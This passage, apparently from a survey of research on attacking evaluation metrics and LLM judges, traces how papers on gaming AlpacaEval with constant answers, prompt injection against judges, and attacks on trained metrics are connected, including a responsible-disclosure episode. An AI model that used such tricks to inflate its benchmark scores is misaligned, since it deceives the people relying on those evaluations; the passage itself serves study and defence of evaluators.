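Knowing the older work would not always have helped. If the developers of AlpacaEval had read about the constant captions and tested a few constant answers before launch, the benchmark would probably have passed, because the persuasive answers that Zheng and colleagues tried first won less than 1% of comparisons. The developers would have needed to search for a better constant answer, as Caglayan and colleagues did with their captions, and to think of imitating the judge's prompt. They would not have got the idea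 of imitating the prompt from the metric literature.

### Links between the two groups of papers

Goto and colleagues connected trained metrics and LLM judges most directly, by attacking both in one experiment. They cite no earlier attack on either, and no research on prompt injection, although they used it against the judges. Instead, they credit a workshop on "metric hacking" at a Japanese conference in 2025. Three of its four organisers had helped develop evaluators that Goto and colleagues later attacked. Deguchi and colleagues' hub text also came out of a workshop, apparently the same one, and Yusuke Sakai is an author of both papers.

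Goto and colleagues also followed a practice from computer security. They told the developers of all four evaluators about the flaws on 22 August and promised not to publish for at least 30 days. All the developers replied within five days.

The Cambridge group made the connection over four years, moving from a spoken-language grader in 2020 to grammar-correction systems in 2022 and LLM judges in 2024. Pombal and colleagues made it in a single paper, where they used both COMET and small LLM judges to select translations and drew on research on LLM judges' preference for their own output to discuss bias in metrics.
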